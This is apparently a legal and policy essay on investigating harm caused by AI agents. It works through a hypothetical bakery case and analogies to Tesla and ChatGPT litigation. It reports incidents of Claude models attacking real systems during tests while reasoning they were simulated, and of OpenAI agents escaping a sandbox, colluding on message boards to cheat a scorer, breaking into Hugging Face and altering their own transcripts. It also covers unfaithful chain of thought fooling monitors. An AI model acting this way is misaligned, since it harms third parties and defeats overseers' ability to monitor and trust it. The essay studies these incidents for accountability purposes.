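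Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn't have key data in a fatal crash*, report that a hacker working for the plaintiffs found the key data within minutes at a Starbucks. The car had automatically marked its own copy for deletion once Tesla's servers confirmed receipt. A manager on Tesla's Autopilot team testified that someone at the company had probably also taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy on its central database. Tesla's lawyer called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety.

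The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to punish Tesla by deciding the case in their favour, or at least by treating the car as defective. Courts usually reserve such penalties for parties that act wilfully or in bad faith, cause real prejudice and wouldn't respond to milder ones. Tesla argued that the plaintiffs had suffered no prejudice because they now had the data. They had been able to recover it because the police had kept two computer parts for five years. Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but ordered the company to pay what the plaintiffs had spent recovering it.

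Both sides then used the data at trial. In the video, the car detects a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away, or about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds away at 62 mph. The plaintiffs had also argued that the car's radar picked up the SUV from over 350 feet, nearly four seconds away. Tesla told the jury that McGee had time to react and that the company would never have hidden such helpful evidence. The plaintiffs' lawyer argued that the car had failed to warn McGee that the road was ending. Carelessness is a believable explanation, because Tesla had little reason to hide the data if it really thought they helped its case. But Tesla called the data helpful after the plaintiffs had already found them.

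In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) breaks down the award into $19.5 million for Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million for Angulo and $200 million in punitive damages. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the data had probably affected the verdict significantly. If so, the jury punished secrecy more severely than the judge had. Tesla called the dispute irrelevant when it asked for a new trial.

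Fortune's *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict* (2025) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement. If Tesla had known that losing would cost $243 million, refusing would have made financial sense only if it thought its chance of losing was below about 25%, ignoring legal fees and the effect on other cases.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal (2026) reported. The case is now before a federal appeals court. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business lobby, has asked the court to overturn the verdict. So have the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If the verdict stands, they want the punitive damages cut to three times the compensatory damages, or about $128 million.

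In a different case, another Florida judge took a harsher view of Tesla's conduct, finding in October 2025 that it had wilfully or deliberately disregarded discovery orders, as CleanTechnica (2025) reported. He found that Tesla's claim to have already produced certain internal reports was demonstrably false. In March, Tesla handed over about 5,200 pages that included none of those reports. In July, four days before the hearing, it produced 123,000 pages of the reports and other testing documents. A harmed person with one lawyer may get little use from that many pages.

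The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to crash data, and that he couldn't extract the data from a similar crash today. Outsiders have even less to work with when an AI agent is hosted, because the police don't hold the computer it ran on. If the developer can't find its record of the bakery's case, the only other copies are any the café chain kept. The bakery's lawyer should write to the developer as well as the chain, because a developer that hasn't heard about the dispute has no reason to stop deleting records as usual.

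### Chats after a death

Privacy is a stronger reason to withhold records when they are someone's conversations. Two lawsuits against OpenAI concern ChatGPT conversations, and the same question of who should have access applies to an agent's logs.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They had found his conversations with ChatGPT and quoted from them in their complaint. OpenAI replied in November that the excerpts needed more context, and said the full history showed that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. It gave the transcripts to the court under seal, which kept them from the public.

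The estate of Suzanne Adams had much less evidence. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. In a lawsuit filed that December, the estate alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions about her. Its lawyers could quote conversations he had posted online, but they alleged that OpenAI had refused to provide the full chat history.

OpenAI relied on a complete chat history in the Raine case while allegedly withholding one in the Adams case. But Adam Raine's parents already had their son's chats, whereas Adams's estate wanted to see Soelberg's account, which Adams had never used. Soelberg may have written there about his health, his finances and living people. If OpenAI gave a dead user's chats to anyone with a plausible claim, living users would have good reason to worry about their own. Many US states also limit an executor's access to a dead person's private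 messages unless that person agreed to it, though it isn't clear whether these laws cover chatbot conversations.

As with trade secrets, these reasons carry less weight in court. In the Raine case, OpenAI itself used sensitive chats as evidence while protecting them, and a judge could have a neutral person remove unrelated material first. Judges have already ordered OpenAI to produce ChatGPT logs in a copyright dispute. OpenAI's privacy argument would be more convincing if the company applied the same rule whether the chats helped or hurt its defence.

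### Arbitration and confidential settlements

Many companies' terms of use send disputes to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the case instead of a court. Arbitration can be quicker and cheaper than a lawsuit, which might suit a bakery that has lost $40,000. But the hearings are usually private, so the public may never learn that there was a case, and each side generally has less power to demand documents from the other.

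In September 2025, a mother told a US Senate subcommittee that Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters, had tried to force her into arbitration because her son had accepted its terms at 15. She said the terms limited the company's liability to $100. Character.AI denied offering her $100 or arguing that its liability in her case was limited to that amount.

The bakery hasn't accepted the developer's terms, so the developer probably couldn't force it into arbitration. But the bakery's supply contract with the café chain might contain an arbitration clause, which a small supplier is unlikely to have negotiated.

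Cases that do reach court often end in a confidential settlement. Settling can get the harmed person money sooner and spare them a painful trial, and the company can pay without admitting fault. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son had died by suicide, along with cases brought by families in Colorado, New York and Texas. They didn't disclose the terms in their court filings. Garcia's case had been heading for trial that November. Her complaint had already made some of her son's chats public, but a trial could have revealed much more about what the companies knew and when.

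Cruise was unusually open about its failures, but Quartz noted that the full terms of its settlement with the pedestrian weren't public. Tesla settled at least four other lawsuits over its driver-assistance technology before trial. It also made a confidential offer to Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, who turned down what they called "a lot of money" because they wanted people to know how Tesla had treated them. If they had accepted, the public might never have heard about the snapshot.

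Few harmed people can afford to do the same. Suppose the agent has wrongly dropped 50 other suppliers, and each would recover $20,000 more on average if the bakery's evidence became public. Keeping the bakery quiet is worth up to $1 million to the café chain. The bakery lost $40,000, so it would find an offer of $100,000 for its silence very hard to refuse. If it accepted, the other 50 suppliers would recover less without knowing about the deal.

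Since 1990, Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act has barred courts from enforcing such agreements when they conceal a public hazard. The act clearly applies to a dangerous car, but it is less clear that it would cover a careless purchasing agent. A broader rule could let the parties keep the amount secret while requiring the company to send the decision trace to a regulator. The chain would probably offer the bakery less under such a rule, because it is paying partly for the bakery's silence.

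## What would stay unexplained with full access

Suppose the café chain, the agent platform and the developer comply with a judge's order to give the bakery's expert everything they hold about the June run. She now has the logs, the stored note, the raw chain of thought and access to the same version of the model. She can mostly establish what happened from the records, and she can often find which input made the difference by running the agent again. It is much harder to find out why the model responds to such inputs the way it does, and even the developer may not know.

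### Notes that no longer exist

Even the account of what happened can have gaps. If the condensing routine overwrote the old note and nobody kept a copy, the expert has only "Bakery late, March and April." She can't reconstruct the original note from that, because the routine could have shortened many different notes to the same words.

She can still test possible originals. Suppose the routine turns "Bakery reported late payments" into "Bakery late" in 20 of 100 tries, and "Bakery delivered late" into the same words in 80 of 100. On its own, this test favours the wrong original by four to one. But the bakery also has signed receipts showing that every delivery arrived on time, which should outweigh the test.

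Agents on long tasks may also summarise their earlier work and continue from the summary. The expert therefore needs to know what text was in the model's context when it made the decision, which may not be everything it read that day. None of this has much to do with how hard models are to understand, and storing old versions of a short note costs almost nothing.

### When the written reasoning leaves something out

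Researchers call a chain of thought faithful if it reflects what led to the model's answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested this by giving Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1 multiple-choice questions, each with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its chain of thought mentioned relying on the hint.

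Claude mentioned the hint 25% of the time and R1 39%. Claude's unfaithful chains of thought were longer on average than its faithful ones, so it wasn't leaving the hint out to save space. The researchers also trained a model on tasks where it could earn rewards by cheating. It learned to cheat in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six set-ups it mentioned the cheat less than 2% of the time.

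If the purchasing agent's chain of thought mentions the note, that is fairly good evidence that the note mattered, but the expert can conclude very little from a chain of thought that never mentions it.

These were multiple-choice questions, however, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) argues that written reasoning reveals more when a task is too hard to do without it. Comparing forty supplier files might be such a task for an older model, but newer models can do more without writing. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), an account of research at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. It also cites OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's chain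 of thought is less useful for catching problems than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Anthropic relied too heavily on written reasoning in 2026. In July, its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* described how Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during security tests. The models were supposed to have no internet access, but the tests were set up incorrectly. Because the models regularly wrote that they were in a simulation, Anthropic said they appeared to have attacked real targets by mistake.

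After a longer investigation, published in September, Anthropic changed its mind and now thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards conclusions that let them continue. Fresh copies of Mythos 5, shown each piece of evidence without the earlier conversation, were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident. Anthropic regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

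Automated monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led them to treat the targets as simulated. Questioning Mythos 5 afterwards didn't settle the matter either, because its answers were inconsistent. It was more likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its reply.

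### Running June again

The expert can run the agent again rather than rely on the model's own account, either with the same inputs (a replay) or with one input changed (a counterfactual test). She would connect the agent to imitation contract and email services so it couldn't cancel anything real.

A model usually chooses its words partly at random, but its answers can vary even with the random choice switched off. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab (2025) switched it off, asked an open-weight model the same question 1,000 times, and got 80 different answers. Servers process requests in batches, and the size of the batch can affect the order in which the computer adds numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can tip a close choice between two words and change the rest of the answer. The researchers got 1,000 identical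 answers after rewriting the software, though it ran more slowly. A developer could make future runs repeatable, but that wouldn't help the expert reproduce a run from June.

Some faults also appear in only a minority of runs. The UK AISI, a government institute that tests AI models, reviewed 122 runs of its security tests and found that agents took unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports such actions in nine of 43 runs for Mythos 5, or 21%. At that rate, a single replay would look normal 79% of the time, and ten replays would all look normal about 10% of the time. A company that says it couldn't reproduce a fault may be telling the truth but not have tried enough times.

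Suppose the bakery's expert runs each version of the June case 100 times, with these invented results.

| Version of the June run | Bakery's contract cancelled |
|---|---|
| Everything as it was | 81 of 100 |
| False note replaced with the original wording | 6 of 100 |
| False note removed, nothing put in its place | 9 of 100 |
| False note kept, but the manager asks the agent to check delivery records | 12 of 100 |
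| False note kept, but with a newer model | 35 of 100 |

Restoring the original wording lowers the cancellation rate by 75 percentage points. The standard error is √(0.81 × 0.19 / 100 + 0.06 × 0.94 / 100), or about 4.6 points, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 66 to 84 points. Removing the note gives a difference of 72 points, with an interval of about 63 to 81. Both differences are too large to plausibly be due to chance.

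But the bakery lost its contract once, and wants to know whether the false note caused that cancellation. If the rates in the table are exact, 81 of every 100 runs with the false note end in cancellation, and 6 would have if the note had been true. At least 75 of the 81 cancellations therefore depended on the false note, so the chance that the bakery's cancellation depended on it is at least about 93%.

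Now suppose the agent had cancelled the contract in 60 of 100 runs with the true note. The false note would still have raised the risk of cancellation by 21 percentage points. But between 21 and 40 of the 81 cancellations (26% to 49%) would have depended on it, so the bakery would probably have lost its contract anyway.

The manager's request mattered too, since asking the agent to check delivery records prevented most of the cancellations. Most cancellations depended on both the false note and the vague request, so the expert can't use the table to divide the blame between them by percentage. She also needs the version that ran in June, because the newer model responded differently. If the developer has retired the June version, a test on its replacement could make the note look much less dangerous than it was.

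Anthropic used the same method, which it calls resampling, on its own incidents. It restarted the models at chosen points, edited the evidence they saw and compared what they did. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was allowed to attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it attacked much less often. Making it clearer to Mythos 5 that its target was real had little effect on its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, which undermined the July explanation.

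An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying the target as real. In most reruns it continued, so Anthropic thinks the original outcome may have been luck. Someone who read only the original record would have overestimated how reliably the model stops.

Reruns are slow and may not reproduce the incident. Anthropic's original runs each took about 10 to 34 hours of active work, so repeating a 20-hour run 100 times would take 2,000 hours of agent time. Websites and other outside systems may have changed since the incident. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which is why Anthropic was cautious about applying the results of its simulated incidents to the real world.

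### Several agents, several causes

Suppose the café chain's accounting firm also uses an agent, and that agent wrongly marked the bakery as "in dispute". The purchasing agent saw both this label and the false note. In 100 reruns with both errors, it cancels the contract 85 times. Correcting only the note reduces this to 83, correcting only the label reduces it to 82, and correcting both reduces it to 5. Each company can still point to a test in which fixing only its own mistake made almost no difference.

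The expert would have missed this if she had changed only one input at a time. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten suspected errors give 1,024 combinations, and running each one 100 times would take 102,400 runs. She would first have to use the logs to narrow the list of suspected errors.

Logs from several agents can be hard to interpret. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Zhang and colleagues collected failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems and asked language models to find the mistake that caused each failure. The best method for identifying the responsible agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best for identifying the exact step only 14.2%. Models have improved a great deal since then, but multi-agent systems have also grown. The evaluator METR had to deal with hundreds of agents when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026.

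Some of this difficulty is still commercial. If the accounting firm refuses to share its logs or lend its agent for a rerun, the expert may be unable to test the combination. Even if every company cooperates, their agents may have influenced one another through dozens of messages, with no single mistake that an investigator could fairly call the cause.

### Why the model reads notes that way

Suppose the reruns show that the note was decisive. The expert still doesn't know why the model didn't ask what "late" meant. With ordinary software, she could look for the rule in the code, but nobody wrote a rule telling the purchasing agent how to interpret "late". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that an ordinary program does something because a person specifically programmed it to, and that generative AI doesn't work like that.

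When a model reads the note, it turns the words into long lists of numbers called activations, which it transforms many times before producing its next word. The developer can record all of these numbers, but working out what they mean is difficult. Researchers in the field of interpretability are trying to do this.

For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and describe how the parts worked together, but a complete account proved difficult to reach. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 6 to 18 months, including investigating why models misbehave. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move by Google DeepMind's team away from ambitious reverse-engineering. Translating activations into text is proving easier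 than giving a complete account, and Anthropic now uses monitors based on tools that do this, though they aren't yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate activations into text. One model writes a description of a list of activations, and a second tries to recreate the activations from that description alone. The researchers train the two together, rewarding descriptions that allow a closer match. The trained pairs recovered about 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

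This can sometimes help explain why a model behaved as it did. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 occasionally replied in Russian to an English question. The descriptions suggested the model had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the questions into English but left the answers in other languages.

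The descriptions can also be wrong. If a text mentions a royal dynasty, the description might name a king who never appears in it. To check whether a description reflected something the model was using, the researchers edited it and fed the change back into the model. In a poem where Claude seemed to be planning to rhyme with "rabbit", this switched the rhyme to "mouse" or "house" only about half the time.

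The method is also poor at uncovering hidden motives. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test in which an AI auditor had to find the hidden motive that researchers had trained into a model. The tool raised the auditor's success rate from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. That is a big improvement, but the rate is still too low for the method to be of much use to the bakery as expert evidence.

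Some researchers are more optimistic. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that we can now understand most neurons, the small units that make up a model, even in models with trillions of parameters. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that individual neurons helped an auditor discover hidden behaviour in models. But knowing what each neuron responds to falls far short of explaining how neurons acting together led an agent to cancel a contract.

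Anthropic found no definitive root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning, even though it had its own models, transcripts and training data. It searched training data going back to the Claude 4 series and found examples of the reasoning in training transcripts, but they hadn't become more common as training went on. Adding more training meant to improve the model's values and behaviour did make the problem less common, so a developer may be able to reduce a fault without knowing where it came from.

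Part of this ignorance results from a business decision. Cofone and Strandburg point out that companies choose how opaque their systems are, and that simpler systems often perform nearly as well. The café chain could have used a fixed rule that anyone could understand, such as flagging any supplier with two missed deliveries. The argument is weaker for tasks such as reading emails, where no simple system does nearly as well as a language model. But the chain could still have used the model to read the emails and a fixed rule to decide whose contract to end.

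### What a legal claim needs

The bakery may need little of this to sue the café chain for breach of contract. It would generally have to show that the chain ended the contract without a reason the contract allowed, and that this cost the bakery money. If the contract permits termination for late deliveries, the delivery receipts may be enough, because the chain is responsible for the cancellation whether a manager or an agent sent the email. If the contract lets the chain leave at any time for any reason, explaining the model's behavior won't help the bakery, however complete the explanation is.

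A negligence claim requires more. The harmed person usually has to show that a company failed to take reasonable care and that the harm wouldn't have happened otherwise. In most civil cases, they only have to show that this is more likely than not. A 93% chance that the false note was decisive would easily meet that standard if the court accepted the reruns as good evidence, but a 26% to 49% chance would not. The bakery would also have to connect the note to somebody's carelessness, such as a developer ignoring test results that showed the routine changing the meaning of notes. Those results would be in documents and emails, so nobody would have to interpret the model's activations. A suit against the developer might still fail, because American courts often reject negligence claims by strangers who have lost only money.

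American courts have also dealt with harms with two causes, each sufficient on its own. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire that the railway had allegedly started may have merged with others before burning the plaintiff's property. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could be liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage, even if another fire would have done the same damage. By similar reasoning, a court might not let the café chain and its accounting firm each escape responsibility by pointing to the other's mistake.

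Courts can sometimes infer a defect from the way a product failed, without requiring the injured person to identify the exact fault. They have also long accepted evidence that a drug caused an injury even when scientists didn't know how it did so. The reason for a model's behaviour matters more if the claimant has to prove that a safer design was possible, because someone has to know what the developer could have changed. Even then, an expert could show that a different prompt, an approval step or extra training prevents the error, without explaining how the change affects the model's internal workings.

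A claim of intentional discrimination may not require knowing the model's motive, because an expert can run another counterfactual test, changing only an applicant's name or sex and comparing the results. The harder legal question would be whose intention counts, and interpretability can't answer that.

Understanding why a model makes a mistake is most useful for preventing the next one. A developer that knows only that two words caused its agent's mistake can correct those words but may miss many similar errors. Regulators and developers therefore have good reason to keep investigating after a court has heard enough to decide who should pay.

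### An excuse and a fair objection

A company can use the difficulty of explaining a model as an excuse for not answering simpler questions. Cofone and Strandburg are as sceptical of this excuse as of trade secrecy claims, and say there is an "exaggerated" view of how far technical opacity prevents useful disclosure. The café chain doesn't need to understand the model to show the bakery the note, or to let an expert rerun the agent.

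A company can reasonably object that partial records mislead people. If the chain released only the agent's written reasoning, a reader might see "late twice, policy allows termination" and conclude that the bakery had delivered late. If it released only the note, readers might blame the condensing routine and overlook the manager's vague request. Anthropic's first account of its incidents shows that even a company with complete records can get the explanation wrong when it hurries.

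This is a good reason to be careful about announcing causes, but a weak one for withholding records from someone who could check them. Anthropic corrected its account within about two months. It also published the full Mythos 5 transcript so that others could test its analysis, and agreed to give METR wide-ranging access for an independent investigation. The café chain could similarly send the bakery the note and the relevant part of the log straight away, list what was missing, and say that it didn't yet know whether the note had caused the cancellation.

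## What OpenAI revealed about its agents' attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, had a far better chance than the bakery of finding out what an AI agent had done to it, because it had its own logs, a security team and a large audience. When OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026, Hugging Face worked out much of what they had done within days. It couldn't tell whose agents they were or what they were trying to achieve, because OpenAI held the records showing this.

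### The attack and the first week

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a cybersecurity test, to measure how well its models could break into software. It ran the agents in an environment that it had tried to seal off from the internet. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some tasks may have had no solution. Agents that got stuck set up a message board to share ideas for cheating. They found a way onto the internet and used login details that other people had left exposed there to get into Hugging Face. The intrusion lasted from 11 to 13 July. About 700 agents took part, most running on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was testing with reduced safeguards.

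Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an autonomous agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish. Hugging Face used AI to go through more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work, so it switched to an open-weight model on its own computers. The company still didn't know which model the attacker had used. It reported the attack to law enforcement.

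OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data were safe. OpenAI's technical report describes how it then discovered its own part in the attack. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI, which at first seemed unrelated to Hugging Face. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and they contacted Hugging Face about cancelling them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them and had found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail of the affair. OpenAI told Hugging Face about its part in the attack on 20 July and told the public on 21 July.

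Nine days after the agents first ran commands on its servers, Hugging Face learned who had attacked it. It already had the server's address, so it might soon have found out by itself, and OpenAI would have looked much worse for keeping quiet. A developer whose agent harms a bakery doesn't face this pressure to disclose.

### What OpenAI published, and when

OpenAI titled its first post "OpenAI and Hugging Face partner to address security incident during model evaluation", which a hurried reader could take for news of a joint project. But in the text, OpenAI (2026) admitted that its models had driven the attack, called the incident unprecedented and described its findings as preliminary.

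Other companies and security researchers wanted more information. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided questions about the incident at a press event on 23 July. The next day OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. Hugging Face published a detailed timeline on 28 July. Willison (2026), in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, noted that people were still waiting for OpenAI to explain how its agents had got out. Fortune (2026) compared Hugging Face's 23 pages with the seven bullet points that OpenAI added to its post at about the same time. The comparison is slightly unfair because OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's document.

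OpenAI disclosed in one of the bullet points that its agents had also used four accounts on four other online services during the attack. It said it would notify the owners of those services, so the account holders might have to rely on the owners to tell them.

On 5 August OpenAI gave a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, and revealed that its agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. It published its full 37-page report on 26 August, 36 days after its first post. The August accounts included several warnings that the July post had left out:

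- In late May, a team inside OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test. The staff on call advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, fixed some of the flaws and resumed cybersecurity tests on 7 July, the day before agents set up a new message board.

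OpenAI said the leaders handling the July outage hadn't known about the message board or understood its significance. It conceded that some of the early signs should have led to an earlier response. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own logs.

The technical report was still vaguer than Hugging Face's in some ways. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it included neither code nor the prompt OpenAI had given the agents. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts that companies can use unchanged or adapt, so the prompt would show whether OpenAI had changed anything that encouraged the agents. OpenAI didn't respond when Forlini asked about it.

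### The outside investigation

OpenAI also let outsiders examine the agents' records. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, sent two staff members, and a researcher from Redwood Research joined them. They worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings and, in unusual detail, the terms they worked under. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

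METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked. This finding corrected OpenAI's July statement that all the evidence showed its models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers before they attacked, but their reasoning showed that they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained this way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include the check they expected. Hugging Face could see from its logs which files the agents took, but it would have been very hard to infer their motive without their messages and reasoning.

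OpenAI chose the period the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. This left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI and the investigators then agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations, and covered the models involved, their instructions, actions and reasoning, and whether they had collaborated or concealed what they did. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour.

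The agreement excluded from the investigation how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate. A court deciding whether OpenAI had been careless would want to know most of this. OpenAI has published its own answer to the training question, which the investigators had no mandate to check. It reviewed a training run that contributed to the main model and found that complex cheating had become more common and that the training had reinforced it.

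OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except a general description of the terms. In return, METR could state at the top of the report whether OpenAI had removed anything important that the two sides couldn't agree on how to describe. METR wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions except where the report noted it. This safeguard is useful because readers at least know that someone independent has seen the missing parts.

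OpenAI set a stricter limit on raw reasoning. The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI cited intellectual property and let them publish only 30 of these quotes. They paraphrased some of the others, but described one only briefly because they weren't sure enough of the agent's meaning to paraphrase it.

Another 70 short excerpts would be far too little text for distillation, and OpenAI itself published more than a dozen in a blog post the same day. It may have worried that the excerpts would reveal something about how it had trained an unreleased model, or that the next investigators would ask for more. Both are commercial reasons, and neither seems strong enough to justify the limit. OpenAI's decision to remove details of the agents' computing budgets is easier to defend, since a competitor could learn something from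 a single number.

METR also admitted that it had held back a little, because a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. In a footnote, it wrote that this concern "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stood by its claims and conclusions. The admission was honest, and most investigators who depend on a company's goodwill probably face the same pressure. But readers can't tell where METR softened its wording, because only the redactions are marked.

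### How much of the record they saw

The investigators could easily have ended up with a much weaker report. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit. It first gave them about 80 transcripts and then about 200 more, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. During the second visit, the investigators searched the transcripts for the agents that had written 15 messages about the attack, and found only three of them. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

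OpenAI then invited the investigators back and gave them about 1,200 transcripts, some of which they already had. It had selected these with a simple search for agents that had used the message board. This time the investigators took 100 messages from the board and found the exact action behind 93 of them. They ended up with about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, which they estimated captured a little over 90% of the board's activity.

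The transcripts OpenAI first chose left out about 70% of the relevant activity. There is no sign that OpenAI meant to mislead anyone, and its own check confirmed the problem. The investigators could show the omission only because they had a second set of records, the messages, to compare with the transcripts. The bakery's expert should also ask for a second set of records. If the café chain gives her the agent's log, she could check it against the contract software's own record of the requests it received.

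The agents caused some of the remaining gaps. METR estimated that they had altered small parts of at least 7% of the transcripts. Other records were incomplete because the agents' computing environments had reset or a transcript had ended early.

The amount of text was a bigger problem, since many transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If each of the 1,300 transcripts were equivalent to 1.5 million words, one person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need 65 years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. It missed a large amount of data in one early chart, reported nonexistent differences between datasets, and often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The model had also taken part in the attack, and although the investigators found no case of it lying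 to them, they weren't confident they would have noticed.

### Sorting the gaps

The table sorts the main gaps by the reason that OpenAI or METR gave. Where neither gave a clear reason, the cause is unknown.

| What is missing | Cause | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the raw reasoning the investigators wanted to quote | Commercial | OpenAI cited intellectual property |
| Details of the main model's training and use, and of the agents' budgets | Commercial | OpenAI cited intellectual property |
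| Advice and analysis from the security firm CrowdStrike | Legal, possibly | OpenAI retained the firm to assist its lawyers, so privilege may apply |
| Reruns using the main model | Security | OpenAI locked the model away after the attack |
| The exact prompt | Unknown | OpenAI didn't respond when asked |
| The name of "Organization 1", a service where agents stored files | Unknown | Perhaps a matter of confidentiality |
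| Why the warnings in May and June didn't stop the tests | Unknown | OpenAI says it is still reviewing its response |
| An independent account of the causes in training | Unknown | Outside the agreed questions, perhaps partly for lack of time |
| Why many agents stopped at the same moment on 12 July | Unknown | METR couldn't explain it, though OpenAI may be able to |
| Nearly 10% of the message-board activity | Technical | Resets and incomplete transcripts |
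| The true content of altered records | Technical | The agents changed them |
| A full reading by people | Technical | Too much text, so AI did most of the analysis |
| The exact time of each action | Technical | OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times quickly enough |

OpenAI could have narrowed some of the technical gaps. It could have recorded the time of each action as the agents ran, and kept a separate copy of the records where the agents couldn't reach it. The investigators could have checked more of the AI's analysis if they'd had more time. These gaps have little to do with how hard it is to understand a neural network.

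Several of the unknown causes are more frustrating because OpenAI could explain them in a sentence. OpenAI might have left out the prompt for security, to avoid embarrassment, or because nobody thought it was important. Someone harmed by an agent would have to respond differently to each reason, but can't tell which one applies.

The locked model is the hardest case. OpenAI still has it, so by the test used for the bakery, locking it counts as commercial opacity, even though the reason was security. OpenAI had good reason to be careful with the model after the attack, and it told METR that its own researchers couldn't use it either. But the lock meant that nobody outside OpenAI could rerun the agents, as the bakery's expert did, to test, for example, whether the model would have attacked if all the tasks had been solvable.

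OpenAI ran a related test and found that a model's tendency to break into computer systems during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the system prompt and software that ChatGPT uses. If that is right, the missing safeguards were a major cause of the attack. Outsiders should be able to check this result. OpenAI could let them rerun the model under supervision on sealed computers, although its last attempt to seal the agents in failed.

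### The case for OpenAI

As Platformer points out, the United States regulates AI companies so lightly that OpenAI didn't have to publish most of this detail. OpenAI also brought in the investigators on 29 July, while its own inquiry was still under way and its staff were very busy. Many companies would have waited until their lawyers had settled on an account.

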